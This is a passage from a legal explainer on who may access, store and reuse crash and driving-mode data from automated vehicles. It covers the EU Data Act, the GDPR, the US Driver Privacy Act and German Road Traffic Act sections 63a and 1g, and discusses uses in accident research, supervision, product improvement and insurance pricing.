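The dispute matters little to an owner in practice, because she can have her own car read anyway. It is mainly about whether she has to pay. Other EU rules help keep the diagnostic port usable. In October 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against Fiat Chrysler, which had required independent garages to register and connect to its server before they could use the port fully. But that case was about repairs, and the type-approval rules behind it do not give a crash victim access to somebody else's car.

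Newer cars should lead to fewer disputes over access, because manufacturers must design connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily and securely by default, and directly where this is relevant and technically feasible. A carmaker that still provides the data only through a workshop will have to explain why it doesn't offer direct access.

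#### What a crash victim gains

The van driver is not a user of the saloon, so the Act gives him no claim against the saloon's manufacturer. If he owns or leases the van, he can ask its manufacturer for data about his own driving, which may help him if the saloon's insurer says he swerved.

The van driver benefits mainly through the keeper's right to the data. Hoeren objected in 2018 that keepers could not pass on data to which they had no right. A keeper who is also a user now has such a right and can tell the manufacturer to send the log directly to the van driver's lawyer. She can no longer refuse a request under Section 63a(3) just because the log is on a server, unless the manufacturer has a valid reason to withhold it. For other data, such as camera images, the van driver still needs her consent or a court order.

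The saloon's insurer is in a better position, because it can ask its customer to name it as the recipient before it decides whether to sue the manufacturer. This could be the Act's most important effect on recourse claims, although the insurer may use the data only for the purposes agreed with her. The right of access covers only data that is still available, so it does not help if the manufacturer has already deleted the data.

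#### Proposed amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Data Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would add another ground for refusing to share data, a high risk that trade secrets would reach non-EU countries with weaker protection. A manufacturer could use this against a user who wants to send data to an analyst abroad. The proposal would not make crash victims users. Because it would alter the rules on refusal, a lawyer facing a refusal should check the current consolidated text.

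### The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015

The United States created a property right, but only in EDR data. The Driver Privacy Act, which Congress passed in December 2015 as part of a transport funding law, makes data retained by an EDR the property of the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle is leased, of the lessee. In Germany, a lessee does not own the chip that stores the data.

Other people may access the data only if:

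- a court or another judicial or administrative authority authorises it
- the owner or lessee consents
- federal safety investigators need them for an investigation or inspection
- they are needed for an emergency medical response
- they are used for traffic safety research

In the last case, and when federal investigators use the data, nobody may disclose the owner's or lessee's personal information.

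With these exceptions, the American right works much like a list of access rights, but the list does not include the injured party. An American van driver would need the saloon owner's consent or a court order to see the EDR file, and in that respect he is no better off than a German driver. He is worse off for the record of who was driving, because the Act contains nothing like Section 63a(3).

The Act hardly covers data on the manufacturer's servers. Its ownership clause applies only to data that an EDR "retains". Its restriction on access also applies to data that an EDR transmits, so a manufacturer needs a legal basis to upload the file. The owner may have provided that basis by agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data.

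Most server data do not come from an EDR. The Act uses the definition in the federal EDR rules, which covers records of the vehicle's movements just before or during a crash and excludes audio and video. The definition does not cover camera footage, lists of detected objects or routine logs from the driving computer. The Act therefore did not make the driver in the Benavides case the owner of the video on Tesla's servers.

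## Who may use and share the data for other purposes

The van driver can get the saloon's log because he has a claim to pursue. A university studying driver takeovers, a city planning a shuttle route or an insurer setting next year's premium has no such claim and needs another legal basis. If the data relate to an identifiable person, that basis must come from the GDPR or a national law that meets its conditions.

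### When crash data are personal data

The driving mode log doesn't record names, but under the GDPR its data are still personal if someone could realistically link them to an individual. In 2023, in a case involving the lorry maker Scania, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably trace it to a person. A garage with the car and its registration certificate can do that, as can the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which runs the central vehicle register. The same log may not be personal data for a researcher if nothing in it can be traced to the car.

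The GDPR protects people who can be identified from a shuttle's data, but not the bus company itself. The shuttle's log records when the technical supervisor approved a manoeuvre, and the duty roster shows who was supervising at the time. The operator may also be able to identify passengers by comparing the shuttle's position with the bookings in its app.

The log of a private car is mostly about whoever was driving. If the woman had borrowed the saloon from her brother, the entries would describe what she did, and he could not consent on her behalf to anyone else using them.

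### Who is responsible for data that stay in the car

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. In January 2016 the German data protection authorities and the carmakers' association VDA issued a joint declaration on vehicle data. In their view, data stored only in the car are collected when someone, often a garage, reads them out, and that party is then responsible. If the car transmits the data, the recipient, usually the manufacturer, is responsible.

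The declaration does not bind the courts, and it is older than Section 63a. Under the declaration, a recorder that the law requires may hold six months of the woman's handovers while there is no one she could hold responsible for the log. Section 63a does not close this gap, because it does not specify who must store the data.

Section 1g names the keeper of a driverless vehicle. In March 2021 the Bundesrat concluded that this probably makes the keeper the controller, because the GDPR lets a national law that sets the purpose and means of processing also name the controller. The Bundestag printed this opinion with the government's reply. In September 2021, Kleemann and Arzt objected in the journal Recht Automobil Wirtschaft that the manufacturer determines the purposes and means in practice.

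Each argument applies to a different part of the data. The keeper is the natural controller for the thirteen categories of data the Act requires, because the keeper must store them and give them to the authorities. If the manufacturer also collects camera images from the shuttle for its own purposes, the manufacturer is the controller for those images. If the two decide together why and how data is processed, the GDPR treats them as joint controllers and requires them to agree on how to divide their duties.

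### The legal basis for storing and passing on data

The GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires. The Bundesrat considered Section 1g such an obligation. Kleemann and Arzt doubted that Section 1g was sufficient, because keepers depend on the manufacturer. But the manufacturer's duty to make storage possible weakens this objection.

For cars with a driver, the transfer of data to a claimant under Section 63a(3) clearly rests on a legal obligation. The legal basis for storing the data is less clear, because the obligation to store it falls on no particular person and so only weakly supports anyone's processing. A controller could instead rely on its legitimate interest in having evidence after a crash, but it must weigh that interest against the driver's privacy.

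Consent is a poor basis for using or sharing the data, because a driver could withdraw it just when the log became important, and a passenger or pedestrian would never have given it.

An employer could also use a company car's log to see which employees respond slowly to takeover requests. A works council has a say over equipment that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, so it could insist on rules that limit the log to crashes. For technical supervisors whom the keeper employs, Section 1g(4) refers to the employee data rule in Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act. In 2023 the Court of Justice cast doubt on part of that rule in a judgment on an almost identical provision in Hesse.

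### The dispute over the 2021 act

The Bundesrat wanted the act on autonomous driving to answer more of these questions. It pointed out that position data could reveal where passengers had been, and considered this a high risk to their rights. The GDPR requires a controller to assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it. The Bundesrat thought it unreasonable to expect this of every keeper, because the vehicles are mass-produced and keepers have little influence over their design. It suggested that the legislature carry out one assessment for everybody, as the GDPR allows.

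The government saw no need. It argued that vehicles could run only in approved operating areas, so people would know their routes anyway. It also expected that most keepers would be companies and that the vehicles would not register their passengers.

This reply is only partly convincing, because an approval may show that a shuttle serves a certain district but not that it stopped outside a particular clinic at 8.40 on a Tuesday. If only one passenger had booked that journey, the operator could work out who went there. The government refused a general assessment, but the duty remained, and each operator had to decide whether the risk was high enough to require one.

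The Bundesrat also asked on what legal basis a vehicle's cameras could record pedestrians and other road users. The government answered that the act was meant to give authorities the data they needed, not to regulate every aspect of data protection, and that the general rules applied. Finding a legal basis under those rules is not simple. Section 1g does not list camera images, so a keeper who stores them cannot claim that the section requires it.

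Three other requests concerned the content and handling of the record:

- **The supervisor's name.** The Bundesrat wanted the keeper to store it with the vehicle data, because victims would otherwise struggle to find out which employee of a control-room contractor had been on duty. The government refused to mix staff details with data produced by the vehicle's operation.
- **Deletion.** The Bundesrat proposed the same limits as in Section 63a. The government supported the aim, but the final act set none for the keeper's own copy.
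- **Anonymisation.** The Bundesrat asked for more specific rules. The government declined to prescribe a technique, so that industry could develop different solutions.

The Bundestag passed the bill on 20 May 2021, eight weeks after the Bundesrat stated its objections. The transport committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), explains the late changes, including the manufacturer's duty to enable data storage and crash victims' right to information from the vehicle's keeper.

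The Greens wanted much stricter rules. Their motion called for anonymisation before any processing of personal data, a data protection audit, and a ban on third parties using the data for new purposes. It would have required manufacturers to prevent vehicles from constantly sending them personal data about keepers, passengers and supervisors. It would also have required quick deletion of data on other road users, since a keeper cannot consent on their behalf. Only the Greens voted for the motion, and the Left abstained.

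The act applies to private keepers, although the carmakers' association, the VDA, objected that the rules did not suit them. It does not create the data trustee that insurers favoured. Kleemann and Arzt reported that the justice ministry also had clear reservations about the data rules, and they thought improvements or a general mobility data act might follow the 2021 election. The amendment of May 2026 did not improve the data rules or introduce such an act.

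The government left the remaining data protection questions to an evaluation. Section 1l requires the transport ministry to examine the 2021 act after the end of 2023, including its compatibility with data protection rules, and to report to the Bundestag. The section sets no deadline for the report and allows a second evaluation by 2030. The Bundesrat had argued that foreseeable legal questions should not wait for the evaluation. The ministry would also have had little to examine in an early evaluation, because even in April 2026 no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit. It could study test vehicles, but not how bus companies handle passengers' data in regular service.

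### Privacy settings and the duty to store

Section 1g(3) requires privacy settings that let the keeper of a driverless vehicle choose how the vehicle stores and transmits data. But Section 1g(1) obliges the keeper to store thirteen categories of data, including the vehicle's position. If the settings let a bus company switch off position recording, the company could break the law by doing so.

The two rules may be compatible because the choices concern the "manner" of storage and transmission. The keeper would then decide how to store the required data, but not whether to store them. For example, the software could let the keeper choose how to encrypt the record or whether the manufacturer receives a copy. It could also let the keeper decide whether to store data outside the list, such as camera images, as long as the driving system does not need to keep them.

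Section 1g(3) of the Act refers to all data processed in autonomous operation and does not distinguish between required and optional data. It also does not specify whether a manufacturer may disable the driving function if the keeper refuses to send it data. The committee's report adds only that the GDPR's rules on privacy by design and privacy-friendly default settings also apply. A bus company should therefore have the manufacturer confirm in the purchase contract that no available setting can delete a required category of data.

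The keeper controls the settings. Passengers and technical supervisors cannot change them, although the data may contain more information about them than about the company. Section 63a, which covers cars with a driver, has no equivalent provision on settings.

### Which further uses the Road Traffic Act covers

| Use | Car with a driver | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Accident research | Allowed with anonymised log data after a crash | Allowed for certain public-interest bodies, with non-personal data from the KBA |
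| Safety supervision by the KBA | No rule on the log | Allowed |
| Checking an operating area | Not applicable | Allowed |
| Product improvement | No rule | No specific rule, but the keeper has settings for transmission |
| Insurance pricing | No rule | Forbidden for anyone who obtained the data for a claim |
| Sale to third parties | No rule | Forbidden for anyone who obtained the data for a claim |

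A use marked "no rule" in the table may still be illegal, because the GDPR applies to personal data and the EU Data Act applies to the manufacturer's use of other vehicle data.

### Accident research

Section 63a(5) allows the transfer of anonymised log data to third parties for accident research if the car was involved in a crash. It does not require anyone to supply the data, nor does it specify who should anonymise them or pay for the work.

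Anonymisation is especially difficult here because the data that Section 63a requires are positions and times. Someone could identify the driver by matching the exact place and minute of a serious crash with a newspaper report. If the sender removes the positions and times, hardly any data are left. It would be better to replace times with intervals and positions with road types. In the invented lorry crash, a researcher could still learn that the driver was on an autobahn and took control seven seconds after the request.

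The restriction to crashes also limits what researchers can find out. Suppose drivers took longer than seven seconds to take over in half of all recorded crashes. That would not show that slow takeovers are dangerous, because drivers might be just as slow on journeys that end safely. Researchers would also need logs from those journeys, which Section 63a(5) does not cover.

Section 63f offers a second route. The version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz allows the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (Bundesanstalt für Straßen- und Verkehrswesen, BASt) to collect personal data such as injuries, medication, alcohol, number plates and experts' accident reports. An expert's report may include data read from the recorders, which would let the institute compare a late takeover with the injuries it may have caused.

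The institute needs the consent of the people concerned. To ask for it, the institute may first obtain their contact details and number plates from whoever recorded the accident, usually the police. If someone refuses or does not agree within three months, the institute must delete that person's data. It must anonymise the rest once the accident file is complete. This procedure protects participants well, but people who fear that they caused a crash may be less willing to take part, which could distort the results.

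### Supervision and planning

The KBA has much broader access to data from driverless vehicles. Under Section 1g(4), it may demand all thirteen categories of data from the keeper if it needs them to monitor safe operation, along with the technical supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. If shuttles of one model kept braking for no reason after an update, the KBA could compare their software versions and speeds without waiting for a crash.

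The KBA must delete the data when it no longer needs them, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service. For a shuttle that runs from 2027 to 2037, the deadline would be in 2040. Whether the data are deleted sooner depends on how strictly the KBA judges its own needs.

Section 1g(5) lets the KBA give non-personal data to universities, other research institutions, and federal, state or local authorities that deal with research, development, transport planning or urban planning. Recipients may use the data only for public-interest purposes related to transport, such as accident research. Carmakers and insurers are not on the list. The Act does not define "research institutions", so an insurer's research centre might try to qualify. The KBA may release the data but does not have to, so this provision gives none of these bodies a right to the data.

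Removing names would not always make the data harmless. The Bundesrat warned that even anonymised records of police vehicles could reveal patrol patterns and tactics. The final Act therefore excludes vehicles intended for the armed forces, police, fire brigades, rescue services and certain other public bodies. A delivery company's competitors could similarly learn a lot about its customers from a few months of routes, but the Act makes no exception for business secrets.

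Under Section 1g(6), the authorities that approve operating areas can obtain the same data as the KBA, including the supervisor's details. On federal trunk roads managed by the federal government, its motorway company has this power instead. Either body may use the data to check whether an area is suitable and whether the operator is meeting the conditions of the approval. If a shuttle needed the supervisor's help at one junction forty times in a month, the authority could require a different route. The deletion rules are the same as for the KBA.

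Cities can get data for traffic management from a separate source. Section 63e lets road authorities collect messages that vehicles automatically broadcast to each other or to roadside equipment. These messages can include speed, steering angle, wiper status and warnings of emergency braking. The authorities may use them only for traffic management and must delete them after analysis. A roadside receiver might therefore pick up the saloon's last message before it hit the van, but the authority could not keep the message as evidence for the van driver.

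### Product improvement

A manufacturer can learn more from ten thousand handovers than from one crash. It may find, for example, that drivers respond more slowly to a sound than to a vibrating seat, or that the system fails to detect vans in low sun. It also has a good reason to collect some of these data because it has a duty to monitor its products after sale.

The Road Traffic Act neither allows nor forbids this use of the driving mode log. In guidelines of March 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats a connected car as terminal equipment, like a phone. A company therefore generally needs the user's consent to read information from the car, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Sending a takeover warning meets that test, but using recorded takeovers to design a later model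 probably does not. Consent given by the keeper at the dealership also does not cover everyone who later drives the car.

In 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen 1.1 million euros over a test car that had filmed traffic near Salzburg to help develop a driver assistance system. The authority objected that the car carried no signs telling people about the cameras, that Volkswagen had no proper contract with the firm driving it, and that the company had not carried out an impact assessment. It did not object to the research itself, so manufacturers can use public roads to improve their systems, but they have to prepare for the recording and disclose it.

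Large data collections also create a security risk. In December 2024, Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible online. For about 460,000 of the cars, the location data was precise enough to show where people lived and worked. This is a strong reason to keep detailed location data in the car and send the manufacturer only what it needs to study a particular fault.

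### Insurance pricing and sale

Motor insurers in Germany already offer telematics tariffs, which give discounts for careful driving measured by an app or a device in the car. Customers choose these tariffs and agree to the monitoring. An insurer could offer a similar discount to drivers who respond promptly to takeover requests, but it would need separate arrangements for other people who use the car.

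The limit on use in Section 1g(7) applies only to driverless vehicles, so it does not cover the log that the insurer obtained after the saloon's collision with the van. The GDPR does, and it prohibits using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The insurer can still downgrade the keeper's no-claims bonus, because the downgrade depends on whether it paid a claim. It should not use the log to classify the woman as an inattentive driver.

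In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting data on drivers' locations and driving behaviour without proper consent and selling it to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used the agencies' reports to raise premiums or refuse cover. An order that became final in January 2026 bars the company from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

A German manufacturer that wanted to sell personal driving data would normally need specific and freely given consent, and a clause hidden in the terms for a navigation service would not be enough. To sell non-personal data, it needs a contract with the user under the Data Act. A bus company has more freedom with data from its own shuttles. Section 1g does not stop it from selling a map company a list of places where its vehicles often brake, as long as the list does not identify passengers or supervisors.
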